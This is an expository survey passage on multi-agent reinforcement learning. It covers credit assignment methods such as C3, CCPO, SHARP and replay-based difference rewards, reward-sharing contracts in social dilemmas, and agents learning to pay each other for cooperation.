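### Help that nobody can see

Malenfant and Richards (2025) showed how fragile the older methods are with a small experiment in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They placed two agents in a grid world with one key and a door for each agent. An agent that opens its own door immediately gets a small reward, and if both doors open, both agents get a larger one. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it so that the second can pick it up.

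Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. When it finds the key, it can't tell whether the other agent has already used it and left it there, so the help is a "hidden gift". An agent that has opened its door loses nothing by dropping the key, so there is no social dilemma, and if training fails, the cause is credit assignment rather than selfishness.

The study tested COMA, VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAPPO, its decentralised version IPPO, plain policy gradients, MAVEN (built for better exploration) and SAF (in which agents exchange learned signals). All had some memory of earlier steps, and all opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. A random agent sometimes drops the key by accident, whereas trained agents mostly learned to keep it. COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN did worst. Their agents stopped dropping the key altogether and also became poor at opening their own doors. Malenfant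 and Richards suspect that the shared value updates mixed one agent's success with the other's lack of reward.

Telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key did not help. Agents trained with plain policy gradients did improve when told which action they had just taken. They could then connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier, and they succeeded far more often than agents acting at random. The more elaborate algorithms still failed. The paper suggests that this may be partly because PPO-based methods limit each policy change, but the question remains open.

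Even the successful agents varied a lot between runs. An agent's expected return in this task has two parts, one from its own door and one from the shared reward:

J = E[Σ γᵗ rᵢ] + E[γᵀ r_c]

The second part depends on what the partner has learned so far, so its value keeps shifting during training. The researchers added a correction term for this. The best version, called self-correction, needs only the agent's own policy, which it uses as a stand-in for the partner's. After seven days of training, plain and corrected agents all reached fairly high success rates, but the self-corrected ones were the most consistent. They were also more consistent than agents using LOLA, an earlier method that needs access to the partner's policy. Self-correction does require that the designer can separate individual from shared rewards.

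A method designed for credit assignment did worse than chance on this task, which people would find trivial. The task has two agents and a tiny map, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures occur elsewhere.

### Checking credit against a replay

Researchers usually judge a critic by how well it predicts the team's return or how well the agents perform after training. Neither check shows whether the critic gives each action the right credit. Moghaddasi built a wildfire simulator to test this directly. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a 64 × 64 grid for up to 100 steps, and each chooses one of 20 actions per step. The simulator can save any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and replay it with one thing changed.

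This makes true difference rewards available. At each step, the simulator spreads the fire once with all the agents' work and once without agent i's:

dᵢ = r(with i's work, same random draw) − r(without it, same random draw)

Both replays must use the same random draw. With separate draws, the fire may spread further in one replay by chance, and the agent gets credit or blame for the difference. In one test, separate draws made the variance of the credit 934 times larger, and 47% of the credits were negative even though no treatment could make the fire worse.

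The experiment trained teams with MAPPO under four kinds of feedback, using eight random seeds for each. The measure was a burn score based on how long each cell burned, so lower scores are better.

| Feedback to each agent | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% |
| Reward for working next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

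Difference rewards beat each alternative for all eight seeds. The gap grew when the rules required ground crews to refill their water and let them start firebreaks from burned ground. Difference rewards then scored 11.3% and the team reward 21.2%, where lower is better. The critic also gave each agent its own credit but did no better than the team reward, so individual feedback alone cannot explain the gain. Half of the policies trained with the critic had stopped changing because of a technical limit on their outputs, but removing the limit did not help.

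Moghaddasi then examined four of the critics, which explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's return. But the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large compared with 16 replays per action, and 20 to 42 times too large in a more precise test with 64 replays. Both before and after training, they ranked the 20 actions almost identically for a hand crew, a bulldozer and an aircraft.

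A critic can predict the outcome of a large random fire well and still badly misjudge one agent's effect on it, because that effect is very small. The critic also learns only from the action the agent took and has to guess about the other 19. The replays have limits too. Even 256 per action were too few to establish which of an agent's actions was best, and a one-step replay gives no credit for a firebreak that stops the fire ten steps later. But the results give good reason to distrust any learned credit that nobody has compared with replays.

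### Replaying a conversation

Rewinding a team of language models can be much easier than rewinding a fire. If each agent reads only text that the system has recorded, that text contains everything needed to restart from any point. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, base a method called C3 on this. It works as follows:

1. Run the team and save the text that each agent read before writing its message.
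2. At one such point, have the agent write several alternative messages.
3. Let the rest of the team finish the task several times from each alternative.
4. Credit each message with its average score minus the average score of the other alternatives.

Suppose a planner writes two plans for a maths problem and a solver tries each one four times. The first plan leads to three correct answers and the second to one. Each plan's credit is its success rate minus the other's, so the first gets 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and the second gets −0.5. The paper calls this credit "exact", meaning it has no systematic error. A single estimate can still be far from the true value, and the standard error here is about 0.3.

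Chen and colleagues checked the estimates against 16 fresh continuations of each message. With four continuations, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference. Two separate sets of 16 had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29, and it still fell short of C3 when given four times as much data.

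How much C3 helped in training depended on the difficulty of the problems. The researchers trained a two-agent team with C3, with MAPPO, and with MAGRPO, which gives both agents the same score for the whole run. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the team reached 82.8% accuracy with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO and 69.3% with MAPPO. On the easier GSM8K, it reached 93.4% with both C3 and MAGRPO. These runs limited each response to 512 tokens. In a smaller comparison with a limit of 2,048, C3 improved on the untrained team by 2.3 points across four benchmarks and MAPPO by 1.2.

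C3 ranks messages less consistently in longer chains. The researchers split the continuations for each message into two halves and checked whether both halves gave the same ranking of the alternatives. For the first agent, the correlation was 0.64 in a two-agent chain, 0.15 in a five-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The noise only about doubled, but the first agent's choice of message came to make almost no difference to the final answer. No method can detect an effect that is almost absent, so the low correlation reflects the team as much as C3.

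The method also fails if something outside the text affects the outcome. Zhang proves that it may be impossible to tell from text alone even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose an agent picks one of two databases according to a status light that the log omits, and it always succeeds. The log would be the same whether the first database always works and the second works only when the light is on, or the other way round. Restoring a conversation also does not restore a web page that has changed or a file that an agent has deleted. C3 therefore requires the system to record every tool result, memory and routing decision, or to draw random ones again.

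C3 assigns credit to messages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists eight levels at which credit can be assigned, from the whole team down to a single token, and finds that the message and orchestrator levels are the least studied. C3 could in principle also assign credit to a recorded decision to create another agent, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on workflows that had at most ten steps and ended in a maths answer that a program could check.

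### Removing an agent

A cheaper approach is to rerun the task without one of the agents. Li and colleagues do this in CCPO, with a Thinker that writes down its reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the score of the pair minus the score of the Solver working alone:

Δ = R(Thinker and Solver) − R(Solver alone)

If the Solver would have been right without the Thinker, the Thinker gets no reward, whereas a shared reward would reinforce whatever it wrote. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward instead combines the results of its runs with and without the Thinker.

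Subtracting the solo score is valid because the Thinker's message has no effect on it. Policy-gradient training raises the probability of some messages at the expense of others, so subtracting the same number from the reward of every possible message changes the noise in the updates but not their average. Li and colleagues show that the noise falls if the solo score is closer to an ideal baseline than zero is, but they do not assume that this always holds.

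CCPO's benefits were small and uneven. It beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models in the main comparison, but by only 1 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems. On AMC23, where one problem is worth 2.5 points, it scored 15 points higher with one model and 12.5 points lower with another. With a different training algorithm, the shared reward did better on MATH500 for the model OLMo 3, scoring 87.0% to CCPO's 84.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, and CCPO used more compute. Removing the Thinker from three trained teams lowered their MATH500 scores by only 1.4 to 4.6 points, so there was little credit to assign.

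*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the same idea to a planner that hands subtasks to workers with tools for searching the web and running code. Its method, SHARP, gives each agent a weighted sum of three rewards:

R = 0.9 × (accuracy of the team's answer) + 0.9 × (the agent's marginal credit) + 0.1 × (share of valid tool calls)

The accuracy reward is the same for everyone. A worker's marginal credit is the team's score minus the team's score with that worker's contribution masked. The planner's marginal credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. Although the "S" in SHARP stands for Shapley, the worker formula is a difference reward because it compares only the full team with the team minus one worker. For the coding team, it would give the tester 30, not the Shapley value of 13.3.

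SHARP averaged 32.6% on four question-answering benchmarks. The paper reports improvements of 23.7% over single agents and 14.1% over other multi-agent systems, but these are relative gains over the averages of several baselines, some untrained. The best competing system, MATPO, which uses a shared reward, averaged 30.8%. Most of the difference came from MuSiQue, where SHARP scored 50.8% and MATPO 47.0% on 200 test questions. On FRAMES, they were nearly equal at 37.3% and 37.1%. Crediting only the workers or only the planner raised the MuSiQue score by a point or less, so the gain depended on crediting both.

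The share of worker calls that improved the answer rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share that harmed it fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. The other calls, more than 80%, made no difference. One of the paper's examples of a harmful worker also shows that grading mistakes can lead to mistakes in credit. Asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781, the worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist. The worker got negative credit because the team's answer failed the accuracy check and the answer without the worker passed.

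A deeper problem with removing an agent is that the others must then work in a situation they have never encountered. Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, trained three agents to describe the left, right and central parts of a chest X-ray and a fourth to combine their descriptions into a report. All four received the same reward, based on how well the report matched a radiologist's. The researchers also tried giving each regional agent a difference reward, computed by having the fourth agent write the report without that agent's description.

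The shared reward did better on every measure of clinical accuracy in both datasets. On one measure, which checks 14 kinds of findings, it scored 0.556 against 0.518. Baba and colleagues explain that the fourth agent had learned to combine three descriptions, so when one was missing, its report reflected how well it coped with the gap as well as how much the missing description contributed. The shared reward also did not produce lazy agents. The left agent's own description scored 0.214 on findings about the left side, slightly above the final report's 0.184, and almost zero on findings about the right side.

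Chen and colleagues show mathematically that more reruns cannot remove this kind of error. Deleting a message changes what the later agents read, which shifts the credit of every alternative message at that point by the same amount. The ranking of one agent's messages stays correct, but comparisons between agents can be wrong. C3 instead replaces the message with another that the same agent might have written, so the later agents still read the kind of message they are used to. This measures whether the message was better than the agent's usual ones, but not whether the team needs the agent at all, which is what someone has to know when deciding which agents to drop or what to pay for them.

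### What the extra runs cost

| Method | Extra work during training |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | None |
| VDN, QMIX | Networks that learn each agent's value, no reruns |
| COMA | A learned critic, no reruns |
| COSAC | A fitted model of the reward, no newly scored runs |
| Wildfire replay | One replayed step per agent at every step |
| CCPO | Runs by the Solver alone, with extra grading |
| SHARP | A run with each worker masked |
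| C3 | Several continuations of each alternative message |
| Exact Shapley value | A run for every possible group |

SHARP roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100, so a heavily used system might eventually save more computation than the extra training required. C3 can reduce the work in a short chain because it regenerates only the messages after the one being evaluated. With two plans and four solutions to each, a two-agent team writes 10 messages, compared with 16 for eight separate runs. In the longer-response comparison, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

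This advantage does not last as teams grow. With four alternatives at every point and four continuations of each, a two-agent chain writes 24 messages per problem and a ten-agent chain writes 760, because each early message requires the rest of the chain to run again. Spreading a fixed budget across more agents doesn't solve the problem, because eight continuations divided among five agents leave fewer than two per agent, which is too few to compare.

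COSAC, the method Deshmukh and colleagues used to train their four-agent programming team, avoids reruns by fitting a reward model that adds up a separate term for each agent, much as VDN does. It uses this model to estimate what the reward would have been if an agent had acted differently. The team learned faster than with other methods that don't use a critic. The model can include interactions between agents, and it handled a test game in which the value of each agent's choice depended entirely on the other's. But the number of possible interactions grows very quickly with team size, and someone has to sort free-form messages into categories suited to the task.

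A plain shared reward does about as well as measured individual credit when the workflow is short and each agent's part is visible in the final product, as in the radiology reports. It also does well when the team already solves most problems, as on GSM8K, or when the last agent could do the task alone. It beats inaccurate individual credit. Measured credit helped most in the wildfire task, where eight agents acted at once for up to 100 steps and luck had a large effect on the outcome.

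Before adopting a more elaborate method of assigning credit, a trainer can test whether an agent's messages affect the team's score. On each of a few dozen tasks, the trainer can have the agent write several different messages at the same point and check whether the final scores differ by more than chance would explain. If they don't, the agent needs a different role or a better prompt more than it needs precise credit.

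## How much reward must agents share before cooperation pays?

Agents can often escape a social dilemma by agreeing in advance to give each other a fixed part of whatever they earn. The total stays the same, so no outsider has to add money. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call the simplest such agreement reward exchange. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

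r′ᵢ = s × rᵢ + [(1 − s) / (n − 1)] × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

Here rᵢ is agent i's reward from the game and r′ᵢ is its reward after the transfers. At s = 1 no agent shares, and at s = 1/n every agent receives the group's average reward.

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent earns 1 for itself by defecting and 3 for its partner by cooperating. Under reward exchange, an agent that cooperates gives up only s, because it would have kept only that fraction of the 1. It also receives 1 − s of the 3 that its partner gains. Cooperation therefore pays when

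3(1 − s) > s, which means s < 3/4

At s = 0.7, for example, the payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.2, 2.8 |
| **A defects** | 2.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now earns 0.2 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. When both cooperate, the transfers cancel and each gets 3, the same as without the agreement.

The threshold of 3/4 is this game's self-interest level, the largest fraction of its own reward each agent can keep while cooperating is still in everyone's interest. At exactly 3/4, the agents are indifferent between cooperating and not cooperating. A high level means agents need to share only a little.

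Larger groups usually have to share more. If defecting earns an agent d and cooperating earns the others c in total, an agent does better by cooperating when the share s of its own reward that it keeps is less than c / [c + (n − 1)d]. With c = 3 and d = 1, three agents can keep 60% of their rewards, ten can keep 25%, and a hundred can keep less than 3%. An agent in a large group gets back only a small part of the benefit it creates for others, so it must also keep less of what it gains by defecting. The threshold never falls below 1/n, because when agents keep that share, each agent's reward rises only when the group's total does.

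### Sharing with the right agents

Equal exchange wastes some of the transfers when an agent's choices affect only a few others. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with two three-player games. In both, a player who defects earns 1. In the symmetrical game, cooperating gives 1.5 to each of the other two players. In the cyclical game, it gives 3 to the next player in a ring.

Under equal exchange, players can keep 3/5 of their rewards in either game. In the cyclical game, only one other player's choice affects each player's reward. If everyone gives a quarter of their reward to that player and nothing to the third, a cooperator gets back a quarter of 3, or 0.75. It would have kept the same amount by defecting, so the threshold rises to 3/4. Favoring one player doesn't help in the symmetrical game, because every player depends equally on both of the others.

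The difference grows with the size of the group. In a ring of a hundred players, each can still keep 3/4. Willis and colleagues also studied a circle in which everyone affects everyone else, but the effect halves with each step of distance. However large the circle, players can keep at least 3/7 of their rewards by sharing only with their two immediate neighbours. This suggests that in a team of AI agents, the reviewer should share rewards with the coder whose work it depends on, but may not need to share them with everyone in the company.

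Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the best transfers for any game that fits in a payoff table. But it has to check every combination of choices, so each extra player roughly triples the time. On a laptop, this took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for seventeen.

The transfers that secure cooperation may still look unfair. Suppose A's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are about three times as large as B's, so that mutual cooperation earns A 9 and B 3. Under the contract that lets both keep as much of their own reward as possible, each gives half to the other, so both end up with 6. A is better off than under mutual defection, where it would get 3, but it could reasonably object to losing its lead. Willis and colleagues leave this question open and suggest judging fairness separately, perhaps with the Shapley value.

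### Estimating the threshold by training agents

Nobody can write out a payoff table for a game like Harvest, so Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level experimentally in a 2025 study. They used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning. Seven agents played Commons Harvest and Clean Up, which are versions of Harvest and Cleanup, and five played Externality Mushrooms.

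The researchers began training with a single agent and added the others one at a time. Each agent learned only from its own reward. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four managed the apples well, but groups of five or more stripped the patches bare because each agent bore a smaller part of the damage it caused.

The researchers then lowered s in steps, training these selfish agents further at each step, and repeated the process with five random seeds. Starting from selfish habits makes the test harder, so if agents that have learned to overharvest still change their behaviour at a given s, cooperation at that level probably doesn't depend on a lucky start. The table gives the group's average total reward near the threshold.

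| Fraction kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level by taking the largest s whose result was not significantly worse than the best one. The estimate was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The Clean Up estimate depends on their significance threshold of 0.1. The result at s = 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, so the more common threshold of 0.05 would have put both games in the same range. With five seeds, the small difference between the two games means little, but the jump in Commons Harvest from 295 to 540 is hard to explain as noise.

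An agent that keeps 29% of each apple gives about 12% to each of the other six agents. It therefore still values an apple it picks itself two and a half times as much as one another agent picks.

In one recorded run of Clean Up, before training with reward exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start of each episode. They left as soon as apples appeared and came back only when pollution had stopped the apples from growing. After the training, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the other agents earned.

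However, aligned incentives did not make the agents good at coordinating. In Commons Harvest, the seven agents together never collected as much as a single agent did alone. Under a team reward, all seven would have earned more if six had stayed out of the way and let one collect alone.

The mushroom game turned out not to be a dilemma, because even a completely selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green mushrooms than red ones. A red mushroom is worth 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one is worth 2, split among all five agents, and a blue one is worth 3, split among the other four. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent gets 1 immediately from eating red and only 0.4 from eating green, but eating green leads to more green mushrooms, and the agent also gets 0.4 each time one of those is eaten, whoever eats it.

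Sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total in this game, and the total was highest when one agent followed the supposedly selfish policy. Agents that trained with four others from the start ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little. Agents that began alone, when a green mushroom gave them the full reward of 2, learned to eat green and kept doing so as others joined. The apparent conflict of interest was a failure to learn about delayed rewards, which no sharing contract would have fixed.

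### Why sharing everything can train worse

Willis and colleagues got their best results in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up with partial sharing, even though full sharing removes every conflict of interest. In a separate test, they put together agents that had trained only alone. These agents did not learn to cooperate without sharing. They learned to cooperate under a team reward, but did better when each kept the fraction of its own reward given by the estimated self-interest level. Keeping slightly more also led to cooperation, though more slowly. The estimated levels are therefore probably stricter than necessary for agents that have not yet learned selfish habits.

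The likely reason is credit assignment. When an agent keeps more of its own reward, its teammates add less noise to what it receives. If seven agents' rewards vary independently and equally, an agent's own reward accounts for a seventh of the variation in a team reward. If the agent keeps 29% of its own reward, that reward accounts for about half of the variation in what it receives. The agent still benefits when the others do well, but it can learn much more easily from its own successes and is less likely to become a lazy agent.

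Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, found a similar effect in Cleanup and could see where the extra reward came from. An agent's "credo" is a set of three weights that add up to 1:

reward = ψ × own reward + φ × team's average + ω × everyone's average

Six agents trained in three teams of two. When each agent was rewarded only with the average reward of all six, typically four cleaned and two picked, and they earned 230 each. With a weight of 0.2 on their own rewards and 0.8 on the average, two cleaned and four picked, and they earned 306 each, 33% more. With these weights, each agent effectively keeps a third of its own reward, because that reward also makes up a sixth of the average.

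Two cleaners were enough to keep the apples growing. But under full sharing, a surplus cleaner received the same reward as the pickers, so it had no incentive to switch to picking. A small personal bonus for picking apples led two of the cleaners to switch. Sharing only within pairs worked nearly as well. When each agent gave its own reward a weight of 0.2 and its pair's reward a weight of 0.8, two of the pairs split into a cleaner and a picker, and the average reward was 299. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, one agent that should have been cleaning kept leaving to pick apples, and the average fell to 250.

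A later paper from the same group, *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023), supports the credit assignment explanation with theory and experiments. It shows that poorly chosen teams make it harder for agents to identify which of their experiences were valuable.

Full reward sharing can train agents as well as partial sharing does. When Radke and colleagues had 25 agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents rewarded only with the group's average reward cooperated with everyone, the best possible result in that game. Cooperating in that game takes a single move, so the agents don't have to sort out roles. The evidence for partial sharing is strongest in tasks where agents have to divide up the work, and so far it comes mainly from a few versions of two grid games.

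### Letting agents choose their own shares

Finding good weights by trial and error takes a lot of computation, since each candidate requires a full training run. In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025), each agent has a second policy that adjusts its credo every 96 episodes. An agent's portion of a shared pool depends on the fraction of its reward that it puts in, so an agent that contributes nothing gets nothing back. A cleaner that has no apples still gets a large portion if it pledges everything.

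Agents that started with full sharing and adjusted their weights earned 34.2% more than agents that kept sharing everything. Radke and colleagues got about the same gain by setting the personal weight to 0.2, so the main benefit of the second policy is removing the need to search for the right weight. The learned weights differed between agents. When the researchers gave those weights to new agents and kept them fixed, the new agents earned slightly more than with any other arrangement in the study. They also divided the proceeds more equally than agents that shared only within teams. In a fuller version of the work, *Adaptive Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (2025), Tilbury and Radke report improvements over full sharing in two environments.

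Shares can also change from moment to moment. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained to decide at every step how to divide their reward between themselves and their neighbours. In one test, 20 agents looked for food worth a reward of 1. They could also attack each other, which earned the attacker 2 and reduced the victim's reward by 4. The average reward per step was 0.66 without sharing, 0.71 with fixed shares and 0.86 with learned shares, and the maximum was roughly 0.95.

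In a simulated network of 36 traffic lights, fixed sharing did not help. Vehicles stopped at an average of 0.80 red lights per intersection, compared with 0.78 without sharing. With learned shares, the figure fell to 0.58. Most lights kept less of their reward during the two rush hours, when a queue at one junction quickly affects the next. The policy that sets the shares learns to maximise the lights' total reward, so the experiment shows which shares are useful to a designer who controls the whole network, but not whether independent owners would choose them.

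In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), which comes closer to that situation, each agent started with 99% of the weight on its own results. Occasionally, an agent makes a small random change to how it divides its reward and trains with it for a while. If its results get worse, it shifts its shares in the opposite direction. The method aims to lower the price of anarchy, which compares the total loss when everyone acts selfishly with the lowest total loss possible.

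One test of D3C used a road network with four drivers and a new shortcut. Taking the shortcut is always quicker for each driver, but when all four take it, the commute rises from 65 minutes to 80. With D3C, the commute fell back to nearly 65 minutes. In Cleanup, agents using D3C earned more than selfish agents and took turns cleaning, so all five collected some apples. With full sharing, two of the five did all the cleaning and the other three picked apples, which is a sensible division of labour. Willis and colleagues point out that D3C fell short of full cooperation in the learning experiments. Full sharing worked better there, unlike in the six-agent version of Cleanup.

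Gemp and colleagues also describe how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its team of five video game players. The developers raised a "team spirit" setting by hand from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. At 0.3, each player kept 76% of its own reward, and at 1.0, all five shared their rewards equally. This schedule lets agents learn the effects of their own actions before they learn to work as a team.

### Markets in reward shares

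Agents can align their interests by selling shares, as companies do. In *Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2022), an agent that buys a share in another receives a fixed dividend from that agent's later rewards, regardless of what either agent does. The framework also includes a market in which agents pay for particular actions.

*Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) tested several arrangements in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. When the rules split all rewards equally, both agents learned to cooperate. When each agent could choose at every step whether to share, and sharing happened only if both agreed, they went back to defecting, because an agent could refuse to share in the same step as it defected.

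Letting the agents trade shares in their rewards restored cooperation. When they traded in blocks of 50%, they first drifted towards defection and were slow to learn to cooperate. When they traded in steps of 10%, cooperation held, and each agent owned about 40% of its own rewards and 60% of the other's. In this game, defecting raises an agent's own reward by 1 and lowers its partner's by 2, so by the earlier reasoning each agent could have kept any share below two-thirds. They had traded away nearly twice as much as they needed to.

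In both arrangements, sharing required the consent of both agents. With tradable shares, however, an agent that had given up part of its reward could not take it back unless the other agreed to reverse the trade. This probably explains why the market worked and the open choice did not.

### What a sharing contract requires

Commitment is easy to arrange inside a simulator. Schmid and colleagues make the environment a trusted party that carries out every trade, and an agent that cannot pay a dividend owes it until it earns a positive reward. Some debts are still unpaid when the episode ends. Outside a simulator, firms that run AI agents would need legal contracts, escrow accounts or software that makes the payments automatically.

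The agents would also have to want to sign the contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents expect mutual defection without a contract, so signing is attractive. In Chicken, defecting is best only if the other agent cooperates. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate can get 4 without a contract but only 3 with one, so it may refuse to sign.

Reward exchange also assumes a common unit that everyone values equally. A trainer can add up apples, but two firms may not agree on how many minutes of computing time equal one satisfied customer. If one agent's rewards are on a scale ten times larger than another's, sharing the same percentage means giving up very different amounts.

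Finally, the agents have to share costs as well as gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reward of 1 that an agent earns by defecting could be the cost it saves by not helping. If the agents share only revenue, a helper gets back 3(1 − s) but pays the full cost of 1. Cooperation then requires s < 2/3 instead of s < 3/4.

With larger costs, even an equal split of revenue can fail. Suppose one firm's agent can use $2 of computing time to do a check that earns another firm $3, leaving the two firms $1 better off in total. If they split revenue equally, the first firm gets $1.50 for spending $2, so it skips the check. If they split profit equally, it still gets $1.50 but bears only $1 of the cost, so it gains $0.50. Splitting revenue runs into Holmström's problem again. Among ten firms that split revenue equally, a firm would do the check only if it cost less than $0.30.

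A firm that pays only half of a joint computing bill has a reason to charge some of its other work to that bill, so its partners would need to see the usage logs.

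## Can agents learn to pay each other for help?

Under a fixed sharing agreement, a partner gets its share whatever it does. Agents can also pay each other for particular behaviour, such as cleaning the river or leaving the last apples on a patch. But the payer has a reason to keep its money once it has been helped, and a helper paid in advance has a reason not to help. Researchers have tried many arrangements, from voluntary gifts to unbreakable contracts. In each, it matters who enforces payment and whether an agent in a strong position can take nearly all of the gain.

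### Voluntary gifts

The simplest method gives each agent an extra action for transferring reward to another agent. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses what the recipient gains. In budget gifting, each agent has a separate allowance for gifts, so giving doesn't reduce its own reward. A trainer can create this allowance from nothing, but firms would need someone to fund it.

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) tested zero-sum gifts in the game Stag Hunt. Two agents each choose to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. Hunting together earns each of them 2, foraging always earns 1, and hunting alone loses 6. If both hunt, neither gains by switching, but hunting is risky because the partner may forage. An agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability p earns 2p − 6(1 − p) on average by hunting, which is more than 1 only if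 p is above 7/8. A gift of 10 from the partner would turn the lone hunter's loss of 6 into a gain of 4.

The table shows how many of 1,024 training runs ended with both agents hunting.

| Cost of hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped when the risk was high, though about four runs in five still ended in foraging. Insurance for an agent that hunts without its partner can't be the whole explanation. An agent decides on its gift without seeing its partner's choice, so the gift adds the same amount to the partner's payoff from foraging as from hunting. The gift doesn't change which choice is better against a given partner, so it must work by changing the course of learning.

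Gifts also disappear once agents have learned the game. With n agents, agent i's payoff is:

payoff from the game − gᵢ + (sum of the others' gifts) / (n − 1)

An agent's own gift, gᵢ, only lowers its payoff, so giving nothing is always best in a game played once. Wang and colleagues used this to prove that gifts add no new equilibria in which agents choose their actions with certainty. This doesn't rule out cooperation in Stag Hunt, where hunting together is already an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, agent A may promise agent B a gift for cooperating, but once B has cooperated, A does better by keeping the gift, so B defects if it foresees this.

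Repeating the game could help, because an agent could stop cooperating with a partner that stops giving. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested this with learning agents built on simulated quantum circuits. With zero-sum gifts, the agents soon stopped giving and both defected. With a gift budget, they cooperated only briefly. But the agents could see only each other's moves, not the gifts, so they had no direct way to punish a partner for giving nothing.

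In the same experiment, the best of several methods based on exchanging tokens led both agents to cooperate in over 87% of rounds. An agent sends a token when its situation is improving, and its partner replies with a positive or negative one. The tokens change the recipient's reward without reducing the sender's, so they work as training rewards but not as money.

### Learning what to pay for

Ordinary reinforcement learning is badly suited to working out whom to pay. It links an action to rewards later in the same episode, but a payment may change the recipient's behaviour only after many episodes of learning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, addressed this with a method called LIO. Each agent has a policy for playing the game and a separate payment function, which takes the other agents' actions as input and sets a payment for each of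 them. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and each one's reward is what it earned plus what others paid it.
2. Each agent updates its policy to raise that total.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each payer calculates how slightly different payments in step 1 would have changed the recipients' new policies, and how that would have changed its own earnings in step 3. It adjusts its payment function accordingly.

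If ηᵢ stands for the settings of agent i's payment function, θⱼ for agent j's updated policy and Jᵢ for agent i's return from the game, the last step follows the gradient

∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θⱼ/∂ηᵢ) × (∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ)

minus a term for the cost of the payments.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose A pays B an amount p for cooperating and q for defecting. B's probability of cooperating then changes in proportion to p − q − 1, where the 1 is what B gives up by cooperating. A gains whenever B cooperates, so A's updates raise p and lower q until B starts to cooperate more. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

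They also tested LIO in Cleanup with two agents on small maps. One agent became the cleaner, while the other picked almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they earned nearly as much as a central controller trained on their joint reward. Selfish agents also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the picker paid much more for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing, but after 40,000 it also paid for misses, probably because its partner had stopped missing and it had "forgotten" the difference.

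In Cleanup, the recipient got the full payment, but the payer's objective counted only one ten-thousandth of it, so a payment of 2 cost the payer 0.0002. Payments were free in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. Yang and colleagues explain that a higher cost can drive payments to zero before the recipient has time to respond. The Cleanup result therefore shows that an agent can discover what to pay for, but not whether it would give up its own apples to do so.

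Better evidence comes from a game called Escape Room, where the payer's objective deducted payments in full. One agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Pairs of LIO agents got close to the maximum total of 9. Agents that could give rewards only as an ordinary action succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

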